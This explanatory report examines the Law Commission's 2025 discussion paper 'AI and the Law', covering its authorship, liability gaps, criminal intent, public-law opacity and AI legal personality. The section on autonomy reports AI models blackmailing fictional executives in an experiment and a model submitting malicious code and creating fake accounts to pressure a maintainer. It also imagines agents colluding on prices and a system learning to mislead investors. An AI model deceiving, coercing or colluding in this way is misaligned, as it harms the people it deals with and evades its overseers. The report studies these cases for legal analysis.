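# Origins and aims of the Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper AI and the Law

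## Who wrote the paper, and how did it come about?

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* is a discussion paper about the legal problems that artificial intelligence (AI) may raise in England and Wales. The Commission, an independent statutory body that reviews the law there and recommends reforms, published it on 31 July 2025 (MLex 2025). The paper is about 30 pages long and makes no proposals for reform. It outlines how machine learning works, describes the features of the technology that fit badly with existing law, and ends with the question of whether an AI system should ever have legal personality, which would allow it to hold rights and duties, and to sue and be sued, in its own name.

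Sir Peter Fraser, Chair of the Law Commission, said in the accompanying notice, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, that the paper aimed to make people more aware of how AI may affect the law and to encourage discussion "as a step towards future law reform, where it is required".

### The Commission and its usual way of working

Parliament set up the Commission through the Law Commissions Act 1965. A Chair and four Commissioners head it, and the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, appoints all five. Each of the four Commissioners covers one area of law: commercial and common law; criminal law; property, family and trust law; or public law and the law in Wales. Civil servants staff their teams. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) reports 73 staff and core funding of £4.83 million. That money comes through the Ministry of Justice, but under a 2015 framework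 document the ministry has "no involvement in the exercise of the Commissioners' judgment".

The Law Commission normally takes on projects in one of two ways. From time to time it must draw up a programme of law reform, a list of projects that it submits to the Lord Chancellor for approval. Outside these programmes, a minister can ask it to take on a particular subject, which is called a ministerial reference. The Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) gives nine criteria for selecting programme projects. Some concern the law itself, such as how unsatisfactory it is and what good would come of changing it. Others are practical: whether the Commission has the expertise, whether there is money for the project, and how far the responsible government department supports it.

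Projects usually follow a set course. Staff first talk informally to specialists and interest groups, and the Commissioners agree a planning document. Scoping work then sets the project's limits. Next, the Commission publishes a consultation paper, which sets out provisional proposals and formally asks the public for responses. The team analyses the responses, and the Commissioners settle their final policy. If the recommendations need legislation, the Commission instructs Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist drafters, to write a Bill. The Commission publishes the final report with an assessment of the likely impact, an analysis of the responses and, usually, the draft Bill.

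This process can take years. For its project on wills, the Commission published a consultation paper in July 2017, paused in 2019 to review the law on weddings, resumed in autumn 2022, consulted again in October 2023 and reported in May 2025. A finished report goes to the government, which is free to ignore it. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the Commission had published 262 law reform reports by March 2026, and governments had implemented 171 of them, or 65%, in whole or in part. The government had not yet answered the wills report.

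### The people who wrote it

The title page of *AI and the Law* lists no author, but the Law Commission wrote at the end of the introduction that various staff had contributed and that a "central team" of three had led the work: Laura Burgoyne as team manager, Michael Workman as lead lawyer and Saiba Ahuja as research assistant. The Commission's research assistants are usually recent law graduates, according to its *Who we are*.

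Workman was on secondment from the law firm Steptoe International (UK) LLP, which describes him as an associate who co-authored the paper. None of the three was a Commissioner, nor were any of the seven colleagues they thanked: Colin Oakley, Connor Johnston, Laura Jones, Nicholas Hoggard, Rob Kaye, Tusmo Ismail and Christopher Long.

The Law Commission published the paper under its own name and with its Chair's endorsement, so it is not a private work of the staff. The Commissioners are responsible for selecting projects and for the content of reports and consultation papers, though the Commission's statement of this rule does not mention discussion papers. On the day of publication, only the Chair, Penney Lewis (criminal law) and Alison Young (public law and the law in Wales) were in office. Nick Hopkins, who was responsible for property, family and trust law, had left at the end of June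 2025, and the commercial and common law post had been vacant since September 2024.

It is less clear which of the four teams produced the paper, because the introduction does not name one. The Commercial and Common Law team is a plausible but unproven candidate. The web address printed on the copyright page as the paper's own belongs to that team's project on friendly societies, which are member-owned insurers. But the hyperlink underneath the printed address leads to the Criminal Law team's project on contempt of court. The likeliest explanation is that somebody reused an earlier publication's template without changing the link, in which case the address is weak evidence of who produced the paper. The Law Commission also did not include the AI paper when it listed the Commercial and Common Law team's projects for 2025-26.

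In the paper's notes, the authors cite an experiment on AI models that the developer Anthropic published on 20 June 2025 and a memorandum between the UK government and OpenAI of 21 July 2025. They were evidently still working on the text ten days before it appeared. The introduction does not give the date they began.

### Sarah Green and the vacant post

*AI and the Law* appeared ten months after Professor Sarah Green left the Law Commission, so the dates do not support the connection people sometimes make between her and the paper. Green, a specialist in private law and technology, became Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law on 1 January 2020 for a five-year term. The Law Commission's notice *Professor Penney Lewis reappointed as Commissioner* records that Green chose to step down from September 2024, a few months before her term ended. She returned to the University of Bristol Law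 School.

Nobody held her post in the meantime. David Hertzell, a former Commissioner, returned in September 2024 as Senior Counsel to the team rather than as a Commissioner. The Law Commission later thanked him for "interim support and leadership", but his name is not in the paper's acknowledgements. In the notice *Appointment of Law Commissioners to the Law Commission* (2025), published on 8 May 2025, the government named Professor Solène Rowan, a contract lawyer at King's College London, as the successor. Her term runs from 8 September 2025 to 7 September 2030, so it began more than five weeks after the paper came out.

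The mistake is easy to make, and the Law Commission's own documents may have contributed to it. Its 2024-25 annual report still printed "Commissioner: Professor Sarah Green" at the head of the Commercial and Common Law chapter, although the same report leaves her out of the list of Commissioners in office at the end of March 2025. When the Commission announced her appointment, it wrote that she and Lewis, who joined on the same day, would help it keep abreast of several emerging subjects, including AI. Green had started her career as an IT specialist, and the Commission emphasised her understanding of software.

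Her work in the post was mostly about other technologies. Her team's work led to the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, which lets businesses use electronic shipping and trade documents with the same legal effect as paper originals. In June 2023 the team reported on digital assets such as crypto-tokens. English law had traditionally recognised two categories of personal property, roughly physical things and enforceable claims, and crypto-tokens did not fit neatly into either. The team concluded that they belonged in a separate category and recommended a statute to confirm it. Parliament passed that statute, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act, in December 2025, more than a year after Green had left. Her team also advised the government on smart legal contracts, in which computer code carries out some or all of the terms, and reviewed the law of arbitration.

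Green's work that most resembles the AI paper is a scoping paper of 11 July 2024 on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online groups that coordinate people and money through rules written in code. A scoping paper examines the current law to find whether and where a reform project is needed. Green, quoted by the University of Bristol, said its aims were to analyse how the law treats DAOs now and to explore how it might develop. Like *AI and the Law*, it was an introduction to an unfamiliar technology and made no formal recommendations. Unlike the AI paper, it began with a government request, and the Department for Business and Trade sponsored it.

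No published evidence shows that Green had a part in *AI and the Law*. She is not among the people thanked in the paper, and the notice of her departure, which lists her work at some length, does not mention a paper on AI. The date work on the paper began is not public, so nobody outside the Commission can rule out an early conversation while she was still there, but that would not make her an author. The earlier Commission work on AI listed in the introduction is on automated vehicles and intimate image abuse, neither of which was her project.

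### Where the idea came from

Both of those projects ended in reports in 2022. The Commission wrote the automated vehicles report jointly with the Scottish Law Commission and published it that January. The Department for Transport broadly accepted the recommendations, consulted further on some points and introduced a Bill in late 2023. This became the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a framework for putting self-driving cars on UK roads safely. The Act left much to detailed regulations, and in its 2025-26 report the Law Commission still classed the recommendations as "in process of implementation".

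The second report dealt with taking or sharing intimate images without consent. AI came into it through deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images of real people. (The report is Law Com No 407; the AI paper's footnote gives the wrong number.) Lewis's criminal law team produced it. Parliament enacted some of its recommendations in the Online Safety Act 2023, and the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, took up those on taking such images and on installing equipment to take them. Both reports dealt with AI as part of a narrower question about what the law should be for a particular kind of car or image.

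The Commission showed a more general interest during the long preparation of its Fourteenth Programme. It consulted the public from 24 March to 31 July 2021 on what should follow the previous programme, which dated from December 2017. The five proposed themes were emerging technology, leaving the European Union, the environment, legal resilience and simplification. The Commission also invited comments on nineteen possible projects, including "automated decision-making" and "product liability and emerging technology", which concerns compensation for harm from defective products. Several others touched on digital matters, including justice in the digital age and the seizure of electronic material. The Commission received around 500 submissions covering nearly 200 topics. Green was a Commissioner at the time, and this is probably her closest recorded connection to the paper's origins.

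In February 2023 the Commission suspended work on the programme, partly because the government was concentrating on its priorities for the rest of the Parliament and partly because the Commission's staff were fully occupied. Sir Nicholas Green, then the Chair (and a different Green), told MPs in October 2023 that talks with the government about new work would resume after the general election. Before the programme appeared, ministers referred six of the nineteen suggestions to the Commission, in whole or in part.

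The work restarted after the July 2024 election. On 16 April 2025 Fraser, Hopkins, Lewis and Young agreed the terms of a programme of ten projects, while the fourth Commissioner's post was still vacant. Two of the projects, on product liability and on automated decision-making in the public sector, bear directly on AI, and both go back to the 2021 list. The programme did not reach Parliament until 4 September 2025. *AI and the Law* came out after the Commissioners had agreed the programme but before the public had seen it, which would explain why the paper could already refer to a "pending" project on product liability.

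None of this proves that the paper grew out of the programme. They share a subject, a period and a Chair, but the Law Commission did not connect them when it set out the programme's history. The planning documents of spring 2025 give little further evidence. The annual report that the House of Commons ordered to be printed on 15 May 2025 does not mention a paper on AI, even in its targets for the coming year. The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2025 to 2026* (2025) lists seventeen current projects, including aviation autonomy but not AI. The plan's closest statement is an undertaking to "inform on challenges of the existing law through means such as scoping papers", which is too general to count as an announcement. The paper was presumably under way by that spring, since it has more than a hundred notes and was published at the end of July.

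Going by these lists, the paper was neither a programme project nor a ministerial reference. The Law Commission included it in an account of its work only afterwards, in the annual report of June 2026. It appears there in a case study on "remaining alive to new issues affecting society", alongside a scoping paper on agricultural law in Wales, with no sponsoring department named for it.

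## Which problems does the paper map in private, criminal and public law?

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* groups problems by features of the technology rather than by area of law, the usual method among lawyers. Its introduction lists three themes: AI's autonomy and adaptiveness, people's interaction with and reliance on it, and its training and data. The body of the paper also has a separate heading for opacity. This arrangement lets a reader follow one feature through several areas of law. Opacity, for example, can prevent an injured person from proving what caused an injury, a visa applicant from learning whether the decision rested on the right facts, and an offender from challenging a risk score that influenced the sentence. But no area gets a full treatment. The paper discusses each mainly through one or two invented examples, and most of its argument depends on them.

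### AI systems and liability gaps

The Law Commission borrowed a definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rather than trying to settle what intelligence is. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The OECD adds that systems differ in how autonomous and adaptive they are once in use.

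AI and the Law defines autonomy as the ability to complete objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight, and adaptiveness as the ability to learn and so change outputs over time. AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at the board game Go, had both. It chose its own moves, including one that expert observers thought unwise but that turned out to be good. Older, rule-based AI was predictable because developers wrote the rules and the same input produced the same output.

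The Commission showed where autonomy was heading with the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps, planning and booking a holiday. It also imagined two competitors' agents fixing prices without either company knowing, and cited an experiment in which AI models blackmailed the executives of a fictional firm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July 2026 test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* records no resulting harm.

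An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Liability for what it does must fall on a person or company, and a liability gap arises when no person or company is liable. The Law Commission thought such gaps could arise, and were more likely with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, but found it hard to predict where they would appear. It did not assume that every gap needs filling, since people and companies already cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable. Its test was whether a gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes of private and criminal liability.

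### A household robot injures an infant

The main private law example is a robot that cleans homes without supervision. Its makers have tested it thoroughly, followed every applicable standard and designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. It injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or determined that the home would be cleaner if the child could not make a mess.

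To win a negligence claim, the family must show that a defendant owed the child a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that harm of this kind was reasonably foreseeable. The Law Commission applied only the later stages of this analysis to the robot, but its general remarks on causation also apply to the example.

Under the "but for" test of factual causation, the family must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If nobody knows why the robot acted as it did, they will struggle to show that different training or a different design would have prevented the injury. The makers might also argue that the robot's unpredicted behaviour was an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the link between their conduct and the injury.

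Both points come up again in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026 on how existing law applies to unintended harm. The Taskforce is a group of legal experts set up with the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, as chair. The statement's drafters consulted Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Commission's paper, and Sarah Green, among others. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks the "but for" test is flexible enough for AI, though opacity may make the evidence hard to obtain. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

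Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the causation gap was more theoretical than real. He pointed out that courts had overcome similar difficulties in claims over mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. He accepted that the law might remain uncertain until courts decided cases. No court appears to have applied the law of negligence to an AI failure yet.

The remaining issue is foreseeability. The Law Commission was not persuaded that the harm was unforeseeable just because the robot had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. In negligence, even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the exact way the harm happens need not be. It may be enough to foresee that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might injure the infant somehow. The Commission also raised the opposite worry, that every harm from an unpredictable system might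 count as foreseeable because, in its words, "unexpected outcomes are expected" with AI.

The claim is more likely to fail on breach. If the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty and are not liable to the family in negligence, even though the harm was foreseeable. The gap in this example has less to do with the strangeness of AI than with the ordinary rule that people are liable in negligence only if they fail to take reasonable care.

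The robot may not be the best illustration of a gap, because it is a physical product and the product liability regime allows claims for defective products without proof of negligence. A purely digital system is a harder case, because the Commission doubted that the regime covers software on its own.

### Who owes the patient a duty of care?

The Law Commission used the example of an AI system for medical diagnosis to show how many businesses may contribute to a single output. A healthcare provider hires a company to build the system. The company obtains a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, and fine-tunes it by training it further for one task. The provider prepares the fine-tuning data with help from a specialist firm, and a software developer writes the program around the model. After testing, the provider's clinicians start using the system on patients.

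If a patient is harmed, the provider probably owed that patient a duty of care, but it may have used the system as intended and acted reasonably. The fault may instead lie with the data firm or the foundation model's developer, and it is unclear whether either owes a duty to a patient it has never dealt with.

Two factors that help to decide this are how close a defendant was to the victim and how much it could have done to prevent the harm. Here they conflict. The provider could have stopped using the system but had little control over its design. The data firm was far from the patient but may have greatly influenced how the system behaves.

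The Commission acknowledged that the law has dealt with long supply chains before. It cited *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of the snail in the ginger beer bottle, which established that a manufacturer can owe a duty to a consumer it has never met. (The Commission described the victim as the purchaser, but a friend had bought the drink for her, so she had no contract to sue on.) The Commission found it unclear how the principle applies to each business in an AI supply chain.

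The Taskforce has since offered a partial answer. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it expects that careless users will be liable for foreseeable harm and that developers of task-specific tools will often owe duties of care. Foundation model developers are generally less exposed to liability when the harm comes from an unforeseeable or poorly tested use of their model. The Taskforce also expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses in the chain, a subject the Commission barely discussed.

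Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect, because its duty is non-delegable, meaning it remains responsible even when it relies on someone else's work. The Commission did not discuss this rule, though the rule makes the Commission's diagnosis example less troubling than it first appears. Most businesses that use AI have no such duty to the people it affects.

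Even after finding the right defendant, the patient may have to prove why the system produced its output. This is likely to require expensive expert evidence, and the developer may protect the technical details as trade secrets.

It is also unclear when a doctor may reasonably disagree with an AI system that reports a tumour and recommends chemotherapy. There is evidence that AI does better than people on some diagnostic tests. The Law Commission asked, but did not decide, whether a doctor who overrode the system could be in breach of duty if the patient then came to harm.

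The Law Commission had no such doubts about lawyers who cite non-existent cases made up by a chatbot. Lawyers must not mislead the court, and they can easily check whether a case exists. A doctor cannot check an AI's diagnosis as easily, and may not know the limits of the data behind it. The Taskforce went further. According to SCL, it thinks professionals may be liable for not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

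### False statements to investors

Most criminal offences require a state of mind as well as an act. Since the law does not treat an AI system as a person, the prosecution has to prove somebody else's knowledge, intention or recklessness.

The Law Commission illustrated this with section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a materially false or misleading statement. The person must also intend the statement to induce someone to make an investment agreement, or be reckless about whether it will. In the example, a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. The system learns that it wins more agreements when it makes false claims about the company's products, so it makes them.

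Even if the company "made" these statements, it would be hard to prove the company knew they were false, because nobody there had seen them. To be reckless, the company must have been aware of a risk and acted unreasonably in taking it. It may not have foreseen that the system would start producing false statements, or it may have thought this so unlikely, given how the developers had trained and tested the system, that using it seemed reasonable. If the prosecution can't prove either knowledge or recklessness, there is no offence, even though the false statements led investors to enter agreements.

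The example may make recklessness look harder to prove than it would be. Elsewhere the Commission called it "well-known" that AI systems hallucinate, meaning they present false information as fact. Managers who let such a system write to investors unchecked would have trouble convincing a jury that they had never thought of the risk. The defence would be stronger if the system had a good record and began making false claims only because of something it learned later.

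When the defendant is a company, the prosecution must also usually attribute a person's state of mind to it. Traditionally, that person had to be the company's "directing mind and will". A 2023 Act made companies liable for certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within the scope of their authority. A Bill to extend this rule was before Parliament when the paper appeared, and the rule has covered every criminal offence since 29 June 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, adds in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) that whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence over decisions, not their job title. These changes don't close the gap in the investor example, because there is no guilty mind to attribute if no manager knew about the false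 statements or recognised the risk.

Investors suing for deceit would face much the same obstacle. Freshfields reports that the Taskforce thinks a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if its developer or user intended the falsehood or was reckless about the truth, and meant someone to believe it.

In a note, the Law Commission cited Mark Dsouza's 2021 chapter "Don't Panic", in which he argues that existing criminal law can cope with AI at least in the medium term. Five years later, AI agents are in ordinary commercial use, and that forecast is due for reassessment.

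### Decisions by public authorities

The Law Commission thought AI's opacity might be a particular problem in public law, because a judge reviewing a public authority's decision often looks at how the authority reached it as well as at the result.

Some systems are opaque because a company keeps the details secret. In the Wisconsin case *State v Loomis* (2016), a court sentenced an offender partly on the basis of COMPAS, a program that estimated the likelihood of reoffending using a method that was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected the offender's challenge, partly because the score had not been the only factor in the sentence. Others are opaque because they are complex. A modern AI model is an enormous mathematical function, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular output.

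Public authorities must take account of all relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. The Commission's example is an application for a spousal visa, where the couple's relationship is relevant and the applicant's hair colour is not. If an official made the decision, a lawyer can ask what the official considered and compare the answer with other evidence. This may be impossible with an AI system, and it is especially hard to show that the system did not use a particular fact. A chatbot's explanation of its answer does not solve the problem, because it comes from the same statistical process as the answer. The problem remains when an official makes the final decision but relies partly on AI, since an error in the system's output can make the official's decision unlawful too.

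Sometimes an authority must also give reasons that are good enough for the person affected to understand the decision and judge whether to challenge it. The Commission cited a 2018 case in which the High Court ruled against the Legal Aid Agency for refusing to disclose the calculator used for an offer on lawyers' fees. The agency could have solved that problem by publishing the calculator, but publishing the details of a complex AI model might not explain anything.

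The opacity of an AI system can make it unclear whether an authority has a duty to act. Under the Children Act 1989, councils must provide accommodation for certain children in need, so a young person's age may decide whether the duty exists. Courts give some deference to an official's judgement of age. The Commission asked how much deference they should give to an AI system that cannot explain its estimate.

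John Zerilli and colleagues, whose 2019 article the Commission cited in two notes, ask whether this holds AI to a stricter standard of transparency than people, since nobody explains a human decision by examining brain cells. The objection has some force, because officials can also give neat reasons that were not their real ones. But public law requires reasons that others can test, not an account of brain cells, and a court has more ways of testing an official's reasons than an AI model's.

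An authority with a discretion must also not "fetter" it, which means that it must consider individual circumstances and not apply a policy rigidly. Officials who routinely accept an AI system's recommendations may stop exercising their own judgement, even though the decision is formally theirs. The Law Commission said this is more likely because people tend to monitor a system less closely as it improves and to trust it over other sources of information. It did not say how much reliance is too much. It cited Robodebt as an example of the possible consequences. This Australian scheme, which used automation to assess and recover welfare debts, was unlawful and caused serious harm.

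### Training and data

The remaining problems come from AI training data. The datasets behind leading models are so large that they include many copyright works and much personal information. On copyright, the Law Commission mainly recorded the dispute over the government's December 2024 proposal to let developers mine protected works unless the owners expressly reserved their rights. On data protection, it doubted that people can give informed consent when nobody can explain how a system will use their data. Bias in the data can also lead to discrimination. An American healthcare algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need, so it identified proportionately fewer very sick Black patients as needing extra care. Researchers could trace that fault because they knew what the algorithm measured, but they may not be able to do the same with an opaque system. Public authorities in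 Britain have to comply with their equality duty even when a system is opaque. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software had a racial or gender bias.

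## Why did the Commission publish a discussion paper and not a consultation on reform?

The Law Commission explained in the introduction that it wanted a wide audience to be able to understand and discuss the legal questions that AI raises. It therefore kept the paper "intentionally high-level", with less detail than its usual publications and no proposals for reform. It hoped that discussion would help to identify the areas of law most in need of change, and it accepted that existing law may cope with some of the problems the paper describes.

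This explains why a general paper contains no proposals, but not why the Commission chose to write one. It could have examined a narrower question in depth, such as who should be liable for a medical AI system. The closest it came to giving a reason was quoting Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, who in 2019 had called the topic of AI and the law "a huge one". It added in an endnote that plenty of reform proposals already existed, and referred readers to several books.

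The Commission did not ask for responses to the paper, which has no consultation questions, no deadline and no address for sending them. The paper does raise many questions, including whether the courts should work out case by case what duties people who use AI have, whether regulators should issue guidance, or whether Parliament should pass a comprehensive statute.

### The cost of uncertainty

The Commission said it was starting the discussion now because legal uncertainty can make it hard to get suitable insurance. Without insurance, some projects will not start, which holds back innovation. If a project goes ahead uninsured and somebody is hurt, the victim may get no help or have to rely on public money.

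An insurer sets its price by estimating how often it will have to pay and how much. If nobody knows whether the developer, the data supplier or the user of an AI system would be liable for an accident, the insurer can only guess at both for each of them.

The Commission gave no figures or examples, so it is hard to tell how large this effect is. It also reported that investment in AI was growing and its uses were spreading, which suggests that uncertainty had not stopped many projects. The argument is probably stronger for household robots or medical diagnosis, where a single claim could be large, than for AI in general. It is also an argument for settling the law, whereas a paper without proposals can at most show businesses and insurers where the doubts are. The discussion paper did reach some of the people concerned, as Airmic (2025), an association of risk managers, reported on it to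 its members that October.

### How it compares with other Commission papers

In a consultation paper, unlike in the AI paper, the Commission formally asks the public to respond to provisional proposals. According to the Law Commission's *How we work*, its consultations attract hundreds of responses a year, and staff read all of them. The Commission was consulting on another new technology only weeks before the AI paper came out. SCL's *Law Commission seeks views about the law on digital assets* (2025) reports that the consultation, open in June 2025, covered reform proposals for digital assets and electronic trade documents in cross-border disputes. Its questions were fairly narrow, chiefly which country's courts should hear a dispute and which country's law should apply.

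The 2024 scoping paper on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) is closer to the AI paper, since it also made no formal recommendations. But the Commission prepared for it with a ten-week call for evidence in the winter of 2022–23, and it reached some definite conclusions. The Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* lists these, including that England and Wales did not currently need a new type of legal entity for DAOs, and that a review of the Companies Act 2006 should consider whether companies need more freedom to use technology in their governance. The Commission mentioned no call for evidence before the AI paper, and the paper has no comparable list of next steps.

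The Commission's 2013 paper on the defences of insanity and automatism (a total lack of control over one's actions) was also called a discussion paper, but its contents were different from the AI paper's. The Commission had first published a scoping paper with 76 questions and received 21 responses. Lawyers and doctors told it that they worked around flaws in the insanity rules, and that the rules on fitness to stand trial needed reform more urgently, so the Commission put that subject first. It still published its provisional proposals on insanity, but did not invite responses. In the paper's summary, *Criminal Liability* (2013), it explained that it was "not in a position, at this stage" to consult on them. The Commissioner in charge said in a press release, *Informing the debate on the insanity defence*, that he would like to return to the subject in due course.

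Insanity became one of the ten projects in the Law Commission's Fourteenth Programme twelve years after the 2013 discussion paper on the subject. The Commission's *The defence of insanity* names that paper as the project's starting point. Work will begin "as soon as resources allow". A discussion paper can therefore be useful long after publication, though the 2013 paper contained worked-out proposals for the new project to start from.

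A still earlier discussion paper, from October 2004, dealt with compensation for people harmed by unlawful acts of public bodies. Bagshaw (2006), in *Monetary remedies in public law*, criticised its reasoning at length. He also observed that it did not formally express the Law Commission's views, because it was a discussion paper and not a consultation paper. If the same is true of *AI and the Law*, the Commissioners are freer to depart from it than from a consultation paper. The Commission later consulted on public bodies' liability, in 2008, but Morgan (2021), in *IRAL’s Missing Remedy*, recalls that the government was so hostile to the proposals that the Commission effectively withdrew them.

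When the Commission calls a document a "discussion paper", it is not formally consulting, but the paper may or may not contain proposals. In Scotland, however, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Our processes*, a discussion paper is the consultation document, which sets out possible solutions and invites comments.

### Circumstances that may have mattered

Several circumstances may also have influenced the choice, though no published source confirms that any of them did.

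The Commission had no approved project on AI as a whole, and such a project would have had trouble meeting its selection criteria. Besides funding and the other criteria described earlier, the Commission considers whether an independent, non-political body should review the subject, how urgent the project is compared with others, and whether it would need to involve Scotland, Northern Ireland or the Welsh Government. Departmental support might also have been hard to secure. Each of the ten projects in the Fourteenth Programme falls to one government department. Product liability, for instance, falls to Business and Trade, and automated decision-making to Justice. No single department is obviously responsible for AI as a whole, and the government had already consulted on copyright, one of the most disputed parts of the subject. The Commission says that it concentrates on the reforms "most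 likely to be implemented", and its 2008 proposals failed without government support.

A short paper also needs fewer resources than a full project. The Law Commission's *Inside Modern Law Reform* (2023) describes it as a small organisation with limited resources and more than 20 projects in progress. The Lord Chancellor's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* describes it as still "fully engaged" in 2026, with some projects from the 2017 programme not yet begun. The AI paper needed a central team of three, one of them on secondment. It also did not need a place on a programme if the Commission relied on its general duty under the 1965 Act to keep the law under review.

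Another possible reason is the timing of the new programme, which the Commissioners had agreed but not yet published. A consultation in July on liability for AI would have overlapped with the product liability project before the Commission had formally announced it. However, the AI paper mentioned that project anyway, which weakens this explanation. The paper did not mention the project on automated decision-making, which the Commission had also agreed, and the reason is not public.

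The vacant post of Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law is the least convincing explanation. The Commercial and Common Law team published a consultation paper on friendly societies in March 2025, six months after the post became vacant, so the vacancy did not prevent it from consulting. It is also uncertain whether that team produced the AI paper.

In 2013 the Commission said that it could not consult at that stage. It gave no such explanation in 2025, and the only reason on record is that it wanted to reach a wide audience.

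### Should AI systems have legal personality?

The Law Commission made no proposals, but it used the last two pages of the main text to discuss the "perhaps radical" option of giving some AI systems legal personality. It chose this option because the inability to sue or prosecute an AI system contributes to many of the problems the paper describes.

Legal systems create legal personality and can decide who or what has it. Companies have it, some Indian temples have a form of it, and New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017. The Commission described it as a bundle of rights and duties, which usually includes the ability to own property and make contracts. The bundle can differ between kinds of legal person, so an AI system could have legal personality without all the rights of a human being.

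The European Parliament had already asked in February 2017 whether increasingly autonomous robots needed a new category of legal personality. Experts in AI and other fields objected in an open letter that creating one would be ethically and legally inappropriate. By the time the Commission published its paper, the letter had 285 signatories and the Parliament's suggestion had gone no further.

The Commission gave three reasons for granting AI systems legal personality. It could fill liability gaps. It could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability for their systems. It might even encourage AI systems to develop safely, since a system that can be liable has an incentive to avoid liability. The Commission also gave two reasons against. Developers might use their systems as "liability shields" to escape reasonable accountability, and letting AI systems hold the money and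 assets needed to pay claims would be complicated.

The Commission did not weigh these reasons against each other, but they are closely connected. The protection from liability that benefits developers puts everyone else at risk. If the cleaning robot in the Commission's earlier example were a legal person, the injured infant's family could sue it, but they would recover nothing unless it had money or insurance. The makers or the owner would presumably have to provide the money or insurance, and Parliament could require them to do so without making the robot a legal person.

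The argument about incentives depends on the AI system responding to the threat of a penalty. Companies respond because the people who run them want to avoid losses. An AI system's response would depend on how its developers designed and trained it, and changing its legal status would not be enough to make it respond.

If some AI systems were to qualify for legal personality, the law would have to specify which. The Commission thought a spam filter should not qualify, but was less sure about AI agents. It reported that theorists had suggested testing how autonomous a system is, how aware it is, and how far it acts intentionally. It did not choose between these tests or say how a court would measure awareness. A company becomes a legal person on registration, and company law does not require the company itself to be aware. A test of awareness for AI would therefore need some justification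 beyond the general idea of legal personality.

Lawmakers would then have to decide what rights and duties a qualifying system should have. One model is the company, with people or companies owning the system as shareholders do. If those owners had limited liability, they would probably have to meet requirements like those for companies, which must register, name their directors and the people who control them, and file annual accounts. A system without owners would still need some form of identification, just as people have names, birth dates and national insurance numbers. The law would also need a way to punish a system that committed a crime.

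Even then, a court would have to decide how careful an AI system must be. In professional negligence cases, courts usually compare the defendant with a reasonable professional, but an AI system may be much better than a professional at some parts of the job and much worse at others. The Commission concluded that it was "not clear presently" that any AI system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but expected people to consider the option more often as the technology improved.

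### How the press and the profession responded

Much of the legal press put legal personality in the headline, including Legal Futures (*Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*), Legal Cheek (*Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025) and Artificial Lawyer (*Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*). Tom Whittaker's *Should AI be given legal personality?*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, did the same.

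The Commission was partly responsible for this. It had called legal personality a potentially radical option in the introduction, ended the paper with it and discussed no other option in as much detail. But it didn't mention legal personality in its own announcement, and neither did Steptoe, the paper's lead lawyer's firm, in its summary.

The articles were mostly more balanced than their headlines. Legal Cheek also covered liability gaps, the insurance argument and the absence of proposals, and Legal Futures gave the arguments on both sides of the personality question. But the coverage lost some of the Commission's caution. The Commission had written that current systems "may not be" advanced enough, and that the question deserved thought in case much more advanced AI arrived soon. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) stated that AI is not yet advanced enough but may become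 so in the near future. The journal also attributed the idea to "the commissioners", though staff had written the paper.

Artificial Lawyer also asked whether a law firm could blame an AI system for a bad contract if the system had legal personality, and whether the company that sold the system would accept that risk. This question applies the Commission's worry about liability shields to the legal profession. The Law Commission had pointed out that, under present law, lawyers are responsible for their own statements however they produce them.

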